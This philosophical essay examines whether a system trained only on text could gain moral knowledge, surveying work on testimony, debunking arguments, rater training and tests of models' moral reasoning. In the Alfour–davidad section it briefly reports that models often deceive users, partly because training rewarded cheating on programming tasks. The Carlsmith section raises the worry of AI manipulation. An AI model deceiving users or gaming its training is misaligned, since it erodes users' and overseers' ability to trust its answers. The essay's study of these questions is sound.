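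A system that starts with no moral understanding has no such structure, much as Harnad's learner with only a Chinese dictionary has no words to start from. The system might build one by practising on explanations, and later texts could then extend it. But if the structure has to include a grasp of why pain is bad, and only someone who has suffered can grasp that, practice won't be enough. Sliwa gives this worry some support in a later paper, *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*. She argues that Hills's list of abilities is too narrow, partly because it can't explain why first-hand experience matters for moral understanding. So although she defends moral testimony, she doesn't think it can replace experience.

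### Why there are no moral prodigies

In *Could Testimony Be the Sole Source of Justification for Moral Belief?*, Erich Jones (2025) takes a more radical view than Sliwa, arguing that philosophers should take seriously the possibility that all justification for moral beliefs ultimately comes from testimony. His most interesting evidence is that there are no moral prodigies. Some children do advanced mathematics, but no child has written a work of moral philosophy to rival Kant's or Mill's, and adults don't ask children for moral advice. We would expect a few such children if people learned ethics by intuition, as some philosophers think they learn mathematics. Learning it from other people, through instruction, proverbs and stories such as Aesop's fables, could be expected to take years.

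One objection is that the first person to say that something was wrong can't have learned it from anyone. Jones replies with Jennifer Lackey's example of a teacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it accurately. Her pupils can come to know that evolution is true even though she doesn't, so perhaps the first moral speaker needed only to be reliable. This doesn't explain what made that speaker reliable, but Jones points out that every theory of moral knowledge has to explain how people's moral beliefs became reliable.

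If testimony is the only source of justification, a text-only system has the only source there is. But there may be no moral prodigies because children lack experience. Aristotle observed in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that young people can become good at geometry but not wise about how to act, because practical wisdom concerns particular situations, which people get to know through experience. A ten-year-old has had only a few years of both instruction and experience, so the lack of prodigies doesn't show which matters. A text-only system would be a better test, since it would have had more instruction than any person and no experience.

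### If no rules can capture it

McDowell, also influenced by Aristotle, argues in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that no set of rules could capture what a virtuous person knows. However carefully someone drafted the rules, applying them mechanically would seem wrong in some cases. According to a teaching handout on the paper, *Virtue and reason III* (2019), if moral reasoning were deduction from rules, people who got stuck on a hard case would simply not be clever enough to apply the rules.

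Jonathan Dancy reaches a similar conclusion in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), where he argues that a fact that counts in favour of an act in one situation can count for nothing, or against it, in another. If a remark will cheer a patient up, that is usually a reason to make it. But it may be a reason not to make it if the patient, once cheerful, will put off visiting his brother until it is too late. If Dancy is right, even Ross's short list of duties is too rigid, because each duty on it always counts in the same direction.

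These arguments are a problem for anyone who hopes to program a machine with a moral code. They are less of a problem for a language model, because pre-training doesn't supply it with a code. Training shapes the model through examples, and McDowell thinks that upbringing shapes people's sensitivity to situations without giving them a complete set of rules. He is arguing against a code that people could state and apply without already sharing a moral outlook. The billions of numbers inside a trained model are not a code of this kind, even if the model is a program and in that sense a set of rules. If every physical mechanism counted as a code, a brain probably would too.

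Learning from examples requires some pattern in them. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in "Ethical Particularism and Patterns" (2000) that if right acts had nothing in common, nobody could learn the word "right" from a limited number of cases and then apply it to new ones. McDowell can accept the pattern but add that people recognise it only because they share certain interests and feelings. He uses Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who learns to add two, reaches 1,000 and then continues 1,004, 1,008, convinced that he is doing the same thing as before. The pupil's earlier answers were all correct, so nobody could have predicted the change from them.

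A text-only system could agree with people about every case in its training data and then disagree with them about a new one. Even if ethics can't be reduced to rules, that doesn't rule out learning it from textual examples. But McDowell explains people's agreement about new cases by their shared reactions, which gives some reason to doubt that a system without their feelings would agree with them. The strength of this doubt depends on how much of those reactions people have put into writing. They have certainly written down many comparisons between cases, but a word like "cruel" may still be hard to apply to new cases if people do so partly by imagining how the victim feels.

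### Who is speaking

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Robert Sparrow (2021) draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita to argue that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person who makes it. Sparrow imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma. If the doctors do everything they can, the father will probably live another ten years in worse health. If they don't, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that predicts very accurately what a panel of ethicists would advise, does what it suggests, and sleeps easily that night. Sparrow considers this foolish, although he sees nothing wrong with using an app to calculate mortgage payments or following an engineer's advice about a car.

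The cases differ, Sparrow argues, because anyone could do the calculation for the borrower but nobody can take over Adam's decision. If the decision proves wrong, the remorse will be Adam's. The most valuable advice would come from someone who has faced a similar choice and takes it seriously. Sparrow remarks that the same sentiment can be profound when a morally admirable person expresses it and banal when printed on a tea towel. A machine has no life behind its words, and no face or body that would let people tell whether it was wise or glib, so at most it can advise people as a book can.

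Sliwa's diagnosis fits Adam well. His question is highly controversial, and he seems to want the app to relieve him of responsibility. Suppose instead that he suspects he favours treatment only because he dreads being alone. He asks the app what he might have overlooked and spends the night thinking about its answer. Using the app this way doesn't seem shallow, and Sparrow needn't object, since he allows that some advice about ethical theory is equally valuable whoever gives it.

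Sparrow's argument is mainly about authority, meaning whether a speaker's words deserve weight because of who is speaking. A person can know something without such authority. A medical student may know that a doctor shouldn't have lied, even if the student says so too glibly for anyone to listen. Sparrow also makes a claim about knowledge, that no body of ethical truths exists that could serve as training data, but this doesn't follow from his argument about authority. If an old nurse's opinion about lying to patients carries weight because of what she has seen, she has presumably learned something from seeing it, and she can write some of it down. Her memoir would also describe the life that gives her opinion its weight, though without her face or tone of voice.

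Sparrow also argues that machines can't act ethically because they can't feel remorse for anything they decide. This objection is about character, and a system without remorse could still have a correct and well-justified view of what the doctor should have done.

### The nice teenager and the wise adult

In *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, Groff and Symons use Aristotle's distinction between good character and full virtue. A person with good character wants to act well and has sound habits. Full virtue also requires practical wisdom, or *phronesis*, the ability to tell what a situation calls for when habits and rules aren't enough. They grant for the sake of argument that a machine trained on enough good decisions might behave like a nice teenager, but deny that it could have the judgment of a wise adult.

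Groff and Symons think a machine could only weigh conflicting values arbitrarily. Suppose developers train it on examples of respect for persons and examples of fairness, and it then has to help allocate scarce medical treatment. A third set of examples might teach it which value should come first, but it might then have to rank that training against something else. In another example, a man has promised to water a colleague's geraniums but then gets a chance to see the band Primus, a lifelong wish. They say that at least some people would forgive him for going, while a teenager might insist that a promise is a promise.

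People learn to weigh values without first learning an endless series of rankings, so there must be some way to learn it. The worry about needing ever more sets of examples seems to go too far, because it would rule out human learning too. Writers also describe conflicts between respect and fairness, what people decided, and how it turned out, and a system can learn from those descriptions. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) found that open-weight models' representations of moral dilemmas are only partly made up of their representations of the values involved, and that most of the variation is specific to the conflict. This suggests that models represent conflicts between values, but not that they resolve them wisely.

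Groff and Symons also say that practical wisdom is by definition a power that no program can capture. If so, fifty years of excellent advice from a machine would not be evidence that it was wise. This definition protects their conclusion but makes it less relevant to whether the machine's answers could amount to knowledge. They concede that little of their argument would be conclusive for a Kantian or a utilitarian.

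Groff and Symons argue mostly about character, since full virtue includes having the right feelings and wanting to act well. But practical wisdom is an intellectual ability, so their argument also bears on knowledge of what to do in hard cases. It does much less to show that a text-only system couldn't know what to do in easy ones. Nice teenagers lack practical wisdom, yet they know that it is wrong to torment a cat. Groff and Symons grant only that a machine might *behave* like such a teenager, which leaves open whether it would also know this.

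Aristotle gave a reason to doubt that moral understanding can be passed on in words, and it doesn't depend on what programs can do. He observed that people don't seem to become doctors by reading medical handbooks, although the handbooks are useful to those who already have experience. The handbooks he knew described how to treat various kinds of patient. A language model can also read what thousands of patients wrote about their treatment. These accounts are still second-hand, but they are much closer to the experience he thought a reader would lack.

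## Does a system trained on text learn what is right, or what people call right?

Anyone who learns from other people's accounts depends on enough of those accounts being right, and pre-training gives a model no direct way to tell which ones are. Suppose 70% of the training passages that begin "Lying to a dying patient is" continue with "wrong" and the other 30% continue with "kind". If the model assigns probability *p* to "wrong" and 1 − *p* to "kind", its average penalty on these passages is −0.7 log *p* − 0.3 log(1 − *p*). This is lowest when *p* is 0.7, regardless of whether such lies are actually wrong, kind or neither.

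A model can predict text more accurately by tracking the writer's opinions. It would then predict "wrong" in a patient's account of a practice and "kind" in an old medical manual's description of the same practice. A perfect predictor would continue a sermon from 1700 as accurately as a utilitarian's essay from 2020, without needing to determine which was correct.

Knowing the truth can still help with prediction. Astronomers have recorded thousands of eclipses, and a model can predict those records efficiently by learning how the earth and moon move, because the eclipses caused the records. But a model can also learn to predict horoscopes without learning whether Mars affects people's love lives. Learning to predict moral writing leads a model towards moral truth only if right and wrong themselves help to explain what people wrote, as the eclipses help to explain the astronomers' records.

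### A hundred and one judges

Unreliable writers can be an excellent source if they make their mistakes independently. Suppose 101 people each judge whether an act is wrong, each is right 60% of the time, and nobody's mistake makes anyone else's more likely. The probability that at least 51 of them are right is the sum, for *k* from 51 to 101, of

(101 choose *k*) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ

which comes to about 0.98. The majority is therefore right about 98% of the time, though no single judge is much better than a coin. This is an instance of a theorem about juries by the eighteenth-century French philosopher Condorcet. A system that had read all 101 opinions could be far more reliable than any of the people who wrote them.

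The judges must be better than chance. If each of 101 judges is right 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. They must also judge independently. If all 101 copy one source that is right 60% of the time, the majority is also right 60% of the time, and adding more copies does not change that.

Partial copying does almost as much damage. Suppose each judge has a 50% chance of copying a common source and otherwise decides independently. When the source is wrong, each judge has only a 30% chance of being right, so the majority is almost always wrong. Overall, the majority is right about 60% of the time, just as if everyone had copied. Even if the chance of copying is only one in six, each judge has just a 50% chance of being right when the source is wrong.

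Much moral writing is copied. Preachers quote scripture, lawyers quote statutes, and parents repeat what their own parents told them. Moral writing also contains some independent evidence, such as agreement between peoples who had no contact, or complaints from people subjected to a custom. A trillion words of moral opinion may therefore contain the judgments of many fewer independent witnesses than it has authors, and nobody knows how many fewer.

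Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, describe in more detail how moral ideas spread, though they don't regard the copying as a defect. They treat values such as fairness as "social objects". A child learns from adults that effort deserves reward, connects other ideas with the word "fair", and then speaks and acts in ways that influence the next child. They call the system of a society's shared meanings the social totality, and think that all the text people have written is a very good model of it. A language model learns how the words in that text relate to one another, so it becomes a small copy of the social totality, including its contradictions. They conclude that even a base model has, in this sense, grasped morality "in concept".

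Pock and colleagues mention one view on which fairness and equality seem like common sense in Western countries because of the French Revolution, whose opponents were silenced by bloodshed. If so, the writers who have praised fairness share a history that makes them less than fully independent witnesses, and a modern training set shows agreement partly because one side eliminated people who disagreed. Equality may still be right, but the number of people who endorse it is weaker evidence than it seems.

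Pock and colleagues also argue that the ideals people put into writing may be a better guide to values than their conduct, because people have done horrible things in the name of good values. They even think having no body is almost an advantage, because a body ties a learner to one point of view, while the social totality consists of what people share. But they admit that cultures with strong oral traditions can disappear from the written record.

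A model that grasps morality "in concept" has learned what people have meant by morality. Pock and colleagues imagine a model that sees nothing wrong with helping a friend spread fake news. They would consider whether its answer reveals a system of moral meaning that really exists in society, instead of correcting it immediately. That is a sensible way to study a society, but the answer could reveal such a system and still be false. They call society as a whole unfair and unjust, and say that people must argue about which values a model should have. In those arguments, people need some standard for preferring one part of the written record to another, and they can't get it from the fact that both parts are in the record.

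### An ancestor common to all the judges

Evolution could be an unnoticed common source of people's moral beliefs. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) explains why this is a worry with an example based on one by the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have any reason to hold it.

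Evolutionary debunking arguments claim that natural selection shaped some or all of our values and does not track moral truth, so those values are unjustified. Sharon Street's version covers all our values, since the ones that helped our ancestors reproduce would have helped whether or not they were true. Other philosophers have tried to debunk only the desire for retribution, or egoism, or the belief that humans matter more than other animals.

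A text-only system is like a pupil whose teachers have all taken the pill, even though the system itself did not evolve. The pupil would learn nothing about baobabs from the teachers' agreement or from reading more of their books.

Dale and Saad discuss alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on appropriate values. Many technical proposals try to align systems with human preferences, partly because social scientists know how to measure them. Dale and Saad doubt that preferences are the right target, since some people are sadists and humanity's moral record is poor. If all our values are deeply mistaken, the alignment problem may have no solution. A developer could tell the system to follow the true moral theory, whatever it is, but the developer's view that it *should* follow that theory is itself a value, so it would be mistaken too.

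The global arguments are the most threatening and, as Dale and Saad say, arguably the least plausible. It may be more reasonable to reject one argument than to give up most of one's beliefs about how to live. Some philosophers also object that such arguments would undermine too many beliefs outside ethics. Even if our values are imperfect, they might be close enough to the truth for a system that shared them to do tolerably well.

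Local debunking arguments discredit only some values, so people could use the others to correct those. A system might give less weight to what people have written in favour of revenge, for instance, but still trust what they have written about suffering. But debunking a value may not show what should replace it. An argument that discredited our partiality towards human beings would not establish how much humans matter compared with AI systems.

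Street responds to her own argument with constructivism, the view that moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would construct from people's actual moral attitudes. Debunking arguments are much weaker against such views. Showing that our table manners come from our attitudes would not debunk etiquette, because our attitudes settle what good table manners are. If constructivism is true, a record of people's attitudes would be excellent material for working out what is right, but the system would still have to carry out the procedure.

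Training data includes the debunking arguments too, so a system could change its values in response to them whether or not they are sound. Dale and Saad regard this as a danger, because if one such argument can move a system away from its intended values, the system could probably go wrong in other ways too. But a system that no argument could change would be unable to correct the people it learned from. Dale and Saad favour a "parliamentary" approach, which draws on the idea of giving several moral views influence in proportion to their plausibility.

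### What the raters add

In *Morality first?*, Sharadin (2024) points out that post-training, in which people tell the model which of its answers are good, solves this problem only as well as the raters' own judgment allows. A system trained this way can learn "whatever we want it to think about morality". He compares a machine that weighs objects with one that people can train to give any answer about their weight. The second machine might give the correct weights, but only if its trainers already knew them.

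Sharadin mainly objects to developers teaching systems moral values before, or apart from, other values such as humour, prudence and good taste. He thinks this strategy makes sense only if morality is more important than other values, methods for teaching it will also work for the others, and different kinds of value mostly interact by outweighing one another. He doubts all three assumptions. If an act is very slightly disrespectful to someone but would improve your own life enormously, it isn't obvious that morality should take priority. And a method that works for one kind of value may fail for another, just as an instrument that detects temperature may not detect air pressure.

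Sharadin's most serious objection is to the third assumption. A joke may be funnier because its target is a horrible person, and less funny if the target is someone everybody loves. So a moral fact can change how funny a joke is without being weighed against the humour. How funny the joke is can in turn affect whether telling it is acceptable. If values depend on one another like this, a system that learned moral values separately from the others would get even the moral ones wrong. A test made up only of moral questions would be a poor way to detect these errors, since it would leave out the same things as the training. Sharadin doesn't claim to have shown that values depend on one another in this way, only that many philosophers take the possibility seriously.

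Sharadin's alternative is to teach all kinds of value together, though he thinks it would be very hard to collect enough labelled examples. Ordinary writing has some advantage here, because a novelist doesn't separate what is cruel in a scene from what is funny or foolish. Pre-training on novels therefore avoids the distortion that worries him, but the system learns only what novelists thought.

Sharadin also holds that knowing every value at stake doesn't settle what to do. Developers must therefore either decide how to trade values off or leave the choice to users, and he thinks they should say which they are doing.

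### Has any model grasped goodness?

Some people think the most capable models have already gone beyond the text they were trained on. Alfour and davidad debate this claim in *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* A natural abstraction is, roughly, a concept that very different learners would all arrive at because the world is organised that way. "Tree" is a plausible example, and "justice" is a less obvious one because our concept of it may owe a lot to human instincts and history.

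The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, thinks that good is a natural abstraction. He believes that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the leading models came to grasp it "rather than merely mirroring human values". He suggests that the most efficient way to become good at strategy is to learn nearly all human concepts and then correct them by finding more coherent explanations. A model that did this with "good" could start from what people call good and arrive at a better concept. It matters a good deal whether he is right. According to a second dialogue, by Vals and davidad, he now thinks it unlikely that much more powerful language models would kill everyone.

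He agrees that the models often deceive their users, and blames this partly on training that rewards cheating in programming tasks. He says a student who has grasped differentiation can still make mistakes in an exam, but she makes different mistakes from a student who hasn't, and she improves faster with practice.

Gabriel Alfour, who runs projects aimed at slowing AI development, thinks that neither people nor models have discovered a concept of good itself. In his view, people's moral ideas work reasonably well close to everyday experience and fail badly elsewhere, and models give contradictory answers depending on how someone asks. He thinks a model can more easily understand what people consider good than what is good. As models get better at understanding what people consider good, their remaining mistakes become harder for people to notice.

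Davidad compares goodness to integration in mathematics. The integral is one simple concept, but calculating integrals takes many apparently unrelated tricks, and people knew the area of a circle centuries before anyone defined the concept. Alfour replies that if ethics were like this, there would be an agreed definition of morality and whole classes of solved moral problems. Davidad offers the rights to life and property, the rule of law and progress in animal welfare as partial solutions. Alfour thinks the many exceptions to those rights show that people don't really understand them. Neither gives the other much reason to change position, because a half-finished discovery of what is right would look very similar to a collection of useful customs.

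Davidad's positive evidence is weaker than his analogy. He says he regained confidence in a natural concept of good mainly by talking to language models about it. He thinks question-and-answer tests don't capture a model's grasp of goodness at all, but that someone with over a thousand hours' experience of models can get a good sense of a new one in about two hours. Alfour objects that anyone who spends so many hours with a system picks up its associations and tastes. If he is right, the most experienced judges are also the least independent. Davidad admits that sceptics have reason to be suspicious.

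Davidad also cites experiments in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area made it behave badly in others. These results suggest that models have a broad concept that separates good conduct from bad, but a broad concept of what people call bad would explain them equally well.

Alfour says he would give some weight to a person's impressions if they came from watching models in many realistic moral situations, or if moral experts shared them. He would give more weight to solutions to old disputes, such as those over euthanasia and prisons, if they became common knowledge without mass delusion caused by language models. He needs that last condition because people who consulted the same few models could come to agree about euthanasia just as 101 judges agree when they copy one source. Davidad predicts that much of the confusion about the classic moral dilemmas will have dissolved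 by 2032.

One commenter on the *Dialogue* suggests that models may understand what each school of thought calls good and report the dominant school's view. As evidence, the commenter says that early versions of DeepSeek's model gave more moralistic answers about drug use when asked in Russian. This is only an anecdote, but asking a model the same question in several languages would be a useful check, because the right advice for an addict may depend on where he lives but shouldn't depend on the language of the question alone. Another commenter worries that a model may know what good means without caring about it.

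### Extending ethics to new cases

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes here only for himself, wants AI systems to reason about new cases in ways that people would endorse on reflection. This target differs from what people now call right, and it may also differ from what is right. Philosophers often start from judgments about familiar cases, look for principles that fit them, and adjust both until they are consistent. A model faces a similar task when it meets a situation unlike anything in its training data.

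He suspects that some of these tasks have no objectively correct answer. Whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, for example, may depend on how we extend existing moral ideas, and there may be several reasonable ways to do so. People could still care that an AI system extended those ideas in their way. If so, teaching a system ethics would be more like bringing it up in a culture than teaching it physics.

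A system would need to be capable of such reasoning and disposed to use it. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced systems to become capable of it, because they will know better than we do what we would endorse. He worries more about whether they will act on this knowledge. A system could predict exactly what a thoughtful person would conclude about pigs and still reason differently when making its own decisions.

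His main example is manipulation. People are fairly sure that brainwashing is manipulative but much less sure about emotional rhetoric. An AI system that could predict exactly how someone would react to every possible sentence would constantly face cases that no human adviser has ever faced. It couldn't always ask people what to do, because the situation might be too complicated to explain or there might be no time. Their approval might also depend on how it described the case, and since it could predict their reaction to each description, choosing one would already be a way of steering them.

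Carlsmith thinks ethics may be harder to evaluate than other subjects that lack quick experiments. People can practise judging long-range forecasts by checking short-range ones, but no later result shows that a moral judgment was correct. Researchers can observe changes in moral opinion but not whether those changes are improvements. He recommends training models on good examples of people working through real dilemmas, using the best human judges to assess arguments they couldn't have produced themselves, and studying what models do when they have the chance to reflect.

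A critical reply below the essay argues that people disagree so much that much of human philosophy must be wrong. Developers would have to either impose their own tradition on everyone or reproduce the whole range of traditions, and the reply rejects both options. It also questions whether human evaluation is safe against a system much better than humans at finding arguments that people will approve of. Realists can also object that people could reflect carefully and still endorse something wrong. Carlsmith's target suits constructivists much better, because for them being right may be nothing more than surviving the right sort of reflection.

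### How a model could correct its sources

Pre-training penalises a model for correcting its sources, so a model that corrects them has to use what it has learned for something other than predicting what an author will write. This is possible in principle, because a model that predicts both astronomers and astrologers well has learned a lot from both, and needs only some reason to rely on the astronomers for questions about the sky.

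People sometimes correct the moral traditions they grew up in, and Bentham's Bulldog argues that AI systems could plausibly mimic whatever gives people philosophical knowledge. Several of the methods people use require no senses. Editors of ancient texts count manuscripts that share an odd mistake as one witness, because they probably descend from one ancestor. Suppose 200 medical manuals recommend lying to the dying, and all of them repeat the same false claim that bad news shortens patients' lives. A system that detected the shared error could count them as little more than one manual. It could also give less weight to opinions that benefited the people who held them.

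Correcting a factual mistake can also change a moral verdict. One commenter on the *Dialogue* asks whether the Aztecs had different values from ours or merely believed, mistakenly, that the gods depended on human sacrifice. If the difference was only in that belief, the Aztecs might have condemned the killings by their own values once they knew that no god needed them. A system that has learned a lot of history and science from reading could find many such errors. It would have more trouble with two traditions that agreed about all the facts but disagreed about whether kindness matters more than honesty, since such values can conflict without either being a mistake.

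Recognising a moral correction is harder than making one. Suppose a model is trained only on writing from a time when nearly every doctor approved of lying to dying patients, and it concludes that the doctors are wrong. Raters from that time would mark this as an error, while we would call it a correction, mainly because we already agree. If a model today concluded that a practice almost everyone accepts is terrible, we would be in the same position as those raters. The model might have found a moral truth, made a mistake, or started to use a concept slightly different from ours.

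We could ask the model for its reasons. If its explanation led people to agree, that would be some evidence that it was right, but less than with a human reformer, since a sufficiently persuasive model might also win people over to a false conclusion. Corrections that rest on facts are easier to trust. If a correction rests on the claims that bad news doesn't shorten patients' lives and that most patients want to hear it, a hospital can check its records and ask its patients without trusting the model's moral judgment. Alfour similarly advises changing only one or two things about familiar reality at a time when reasoning in general. That would make small corrections easier to check, but would help less with one as large as the abolition of slavery.

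Researchers could also train a model only on writing from before some date and test whether it reaches moral views that people accepted only later. Success would show that the old texts contained enough to derive those views, and that the model had done more than repeat the majority. But the researchers would have to score its answers against present-day moral opinion, so they would count a correct answer as an error wherever present-day opinion is wrong.

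## What do tests of language models show about their grasp of ethics?

In 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues released Delphi, a language model that gave verdicts on everyday situations described in a sentence or two. They had trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million moral judgments by crowdworkers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* points out that the collection's makers published it as a record of what the participants thought, not as a standard of right conduct. Testing Delphi against more judgments of this kind could therefore show only how well it had learned what people call right.

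*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) describes 2022 work by Albrecht and colleagues, who found that models could beat people on ethics datasets while making basic moral errors that people rarely make. Albrecht's group could also reverse a model's verdict by rewording a case without changing anything morally important. Kilov and colleagues compare predicting people's moral verdicts with predicting their answers to arithmetic questions. Many people believe that dividing a number always makes it smaller, so a perfect predictor of their answers would repeat the mistake.

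### What most tests measure

*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that test the moral competence of language models. All but one ask the models for verdicts, and 52 score the answers against some reference, such as the judgments of crowdworkers or experts. Only 33 ask for reasons, and 28 check whether a model judges similar cases consistently.

A model's agreement with crowdworkers is evidence of ethical knowledge only to the extent that the crowdworkers are right. Snoswell and colleagues want researchers to stop scoring models against a supposed moral truth, because reasonable people disagree about many moral questions. A moral realist could reply that disagreement doesn't rule out a right answer, but researchers would still lack an answer key that everyone accepts.

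The test cases are another weakness. Of the 69 papers, 66 use a fixed set of cases, which newer models may have read during training. The sets range from 8 vignettes in medical ethics to more than 97,000 variations on the trolley problem. Nearly all the sets also leave out morally irrelevant details. By the survey's count, only one paper gave models a raw stream of information and left them to find the morally relevant details.

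The story of the doctor's lie is one of these tidy cases. It includes little besides the scan, the man's question and the false answer. Someone reviewing the ward's records would find the scan result on one page and a note about a cheerful conversation on another, with entries about meals and visiting hours in between. She would have to notice the mismatch before she could ask whether anyone had done wrong.

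### Picking out what matters

Kilov and colleagues tested this kind of noticing in two experiments with six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. For each case, a model had to list the morally relevant features, divide 100 points among them by importance, explain why each mattered, give an overall judgment and name any further information that would help. Members of the public answered the same questions. Other people then compared the answers in pairs and judged which was better in each respect.

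The first experiment used twelve published vignettes and 590 judges. No model did significantly worse than the public in any respect, and four of the six did better at identifying the relevant features. For the second experiment, the researchers prepared twelve new cases from an unpublished collection, so the models couldn't have read them. They removed morally loaded words and left the relevant features among irrelevant details. The 586 new judges rated Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 significantly worse than the public at identifying the relevant features, and the other three models about as good as the public. None of the six differed significantly from the public in giving reasons or reaching a clear conclusion.

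The researchers summarised the judges' choices with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a skill score, β. The probability that the judges prefer system *i* to system *j* is then

1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ))

Both models' scores differed modestly from the public's score of zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored −0.35 for identifying features in the new cases, so judges would prefer its answer to the human one about 41% of the time. GPT-4o scored 0.33 on the published cases, so judges would prefer its answer about 58% of the time.

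The comparison also favoured people. The researchers collected several human answers to each case and used the best one, chosen partly for how extensive and persuasive its reasons were, but they used each model's first answer. They did this in both experiments, so it doesn't explain why the models did worse in the second. But the cases, the human respondents and the judges all changed between experiments, with most of the judges living in North America for the first and in the United Kingdom for the second. A better test would give the same cases to the same people with and without the irrelevant details.

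The second experiment included answers from professional philosophers, and the judges didn't rate these any higher than the public's. Philosophers may be no better than other people at spotting what matters, or they may be better and untrained judges can't tell. In the second case, the experiment measures what the public finds convincing.

The results on the new cases are evidence about understanding, because someone who grasps why an act is wrong should be able to find the reason in an unfamiliar case. Memorised text can't explain them, but post-training might, since all six models were assistants whose developers had already shaped how they answer. Even the new cases were easier than real life, because someone had already put the relevant facts into words.

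### Reconstructing a moral argument

In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tested moral reasoning without asking for verdicts. They took arguments from encyclopedia articles on the main moral theories, gave models either the premises or the conclusion, and tested whether they could supply the rest. One argument is about an imaginary machine that would give people a life of pure pleasure cut off from reality. Its premises are that refusing the machine would be irrational if pleasure and pain were all that mattered, and that refusing it isn't irrational. The conclusion is that pleasure isn't the only thing valuable in itself.

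The researchers scored the answers by precision, *P*, the share of a model's statements that match the reference argument, and recall, *R*, the share of the reference argument that the model found. They combined the two into a single score:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51, where a perfect answer scores 1. A model can score this low even when it finds the right conclusion. If it lists three possible conclusions and one is exactly right, its precision is 1/3 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is only 0.5. The researchers read the reasoning that Claude Opus 4.5 produced during the test and found that the model often lost points this way. Models also split a compound claim into two correct halves and got no credit for either.

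Kierans and colleagues then varied the instructions for five models. When they told Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to supply, its score on those questions rose from 0.51 to 0.66. A short explanation of what counts as an argument's conclusion raised three models' scores by 0.07 to 0.11 when the prompt named the moral theory. Each model scored between 0.65 and 0.68 with its best instructions, but these scores overstate their performance because the researchers picked those instructions after seeing the results. Using the same improved instructions for every model raised the average score from 0.51 to 0.58.

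The format of the answers explains a good part of the low scores. It is hard to say how much of the remaining gap is due to poor reasoning, because no human experts have taken the test and the model that graded the answers agreed only moderately with a human grader (about 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Memorisation is a serious worry because these are famous arguments from a widely read encyclopedia. When Kierans and colleagues removed the encyclopedia passage and left only the premises, most models did about as well as before, and some did better. They take this to show that the models already knew the arguments. But anyone who can reason should be able to reach the conclusion from the premises alone, so reasoning would explain the result just as well as memory.

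Changing a premise would help show whether a model is following an argument or recalling it. Suppose the second premise of the machine argument said that it *is* irrational to refuse. Nothing would then follow about whether pleasure is all that matters, since refusing could be irrational for some other reason. A model relying on memory would probably still give the famous conclusion, while one that followed the argument would identify it as invalid.

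Supplying premises for a moral conclusion resembles giving the right reason for a verdict, which is one of the abilities on Hills's list. But someone can reconstruct an argument without accepting it, as an atheist can with an argument for God's existence. A good score would show that a model knows how people argue for moral conclusions, but not that it can tell which premises are true.

### Moral judgments without human labels

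All the models in these experiments had been through post-training, so the experiments can't show what a model learns from text alone. Alizadeh and colleagues therefore used four base models, the largest of which was Llama-3.1-70B. Base models come close to a system that learns only from text.

Asking a base model directly doesn't work well, because it continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. On claims from the Norm Bank such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", the base version of Llama-3.1-8B did only slightly better than chance. The researchers instead used a procedure called Internal Coherence Maximization, which searches for the set of labels that makes most sense to the model:

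1. Label a few claims "true" or "false" at random.
2. Propose a label for another claim, or a new label for one that already has one.
3. Score all the labels together. The score rises when the model can easily predict each label from all the others, and falls when labels contradict each other, as when A is better than B and B is better than A.
4. Keep the new label if the score improves, and occasionally even if it doesn't, so that the search doesn't get stuck.

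The procedure uses no human judgments about which claims are true, but its final labels agreed with the crowdworkers at least 81% of the time for all four models. The post-trained versions of the same models agreed less often when the researchers asked them directly. On everyday moral judgments from another benchmark, ETHICS, the procedure raised the accuracy of the small model Mistral-7B from 67% to 96%.

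The models did worst on the part of ETHICS based on utilitarianism, where they had to choose the more pleasant of two experiences. Mistral-7B improved only from 49% to 60%, but Llama-3.1-70B reached 82% on the same questions. The smaller models' poor results may therefore have had more to do with their size than with a lack of feelings, which would matter if comparing experiences requires having had some.

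Post-training can't explain these results, but the models may have memorized answers from their training text. Both benchmarks had been public for years before these models came out, and some of the ETHICS cases came from a popular internet forum. The poor results from asking directly don't rule this out, because a base model may have memorized an answer and still fail to give it.

A more serious limitation is that the procedure selects whichever distinction the model can apply most predictably, and "wrong" and "what most people call wrong" give the same label to nearly every claim in a crowdsourced benchmark. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that base models have a latent capacity for moral reasoning. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that a model can learn from text alone how people sort everyday acts into right and wrong. Whether this amounts to ethical knowledge depends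 on how reliable those people's judgments are.

They also tested whether models recognise human rights equally for 213 social groups, using sentences such as "women have the right to equal pay". The base models failed to affirm about 12% of the rights when asked directly, compared with about 4% under the procedure. Every model did better when the sentence said that a group *should* have the right. The researchers count any failure to affirm as bias, but a model that denies that a group *has* a right may be describing the world correctly. The improvement with "should" suggests that the models had learned to distinguish the rights people have from the rights they ought to have.

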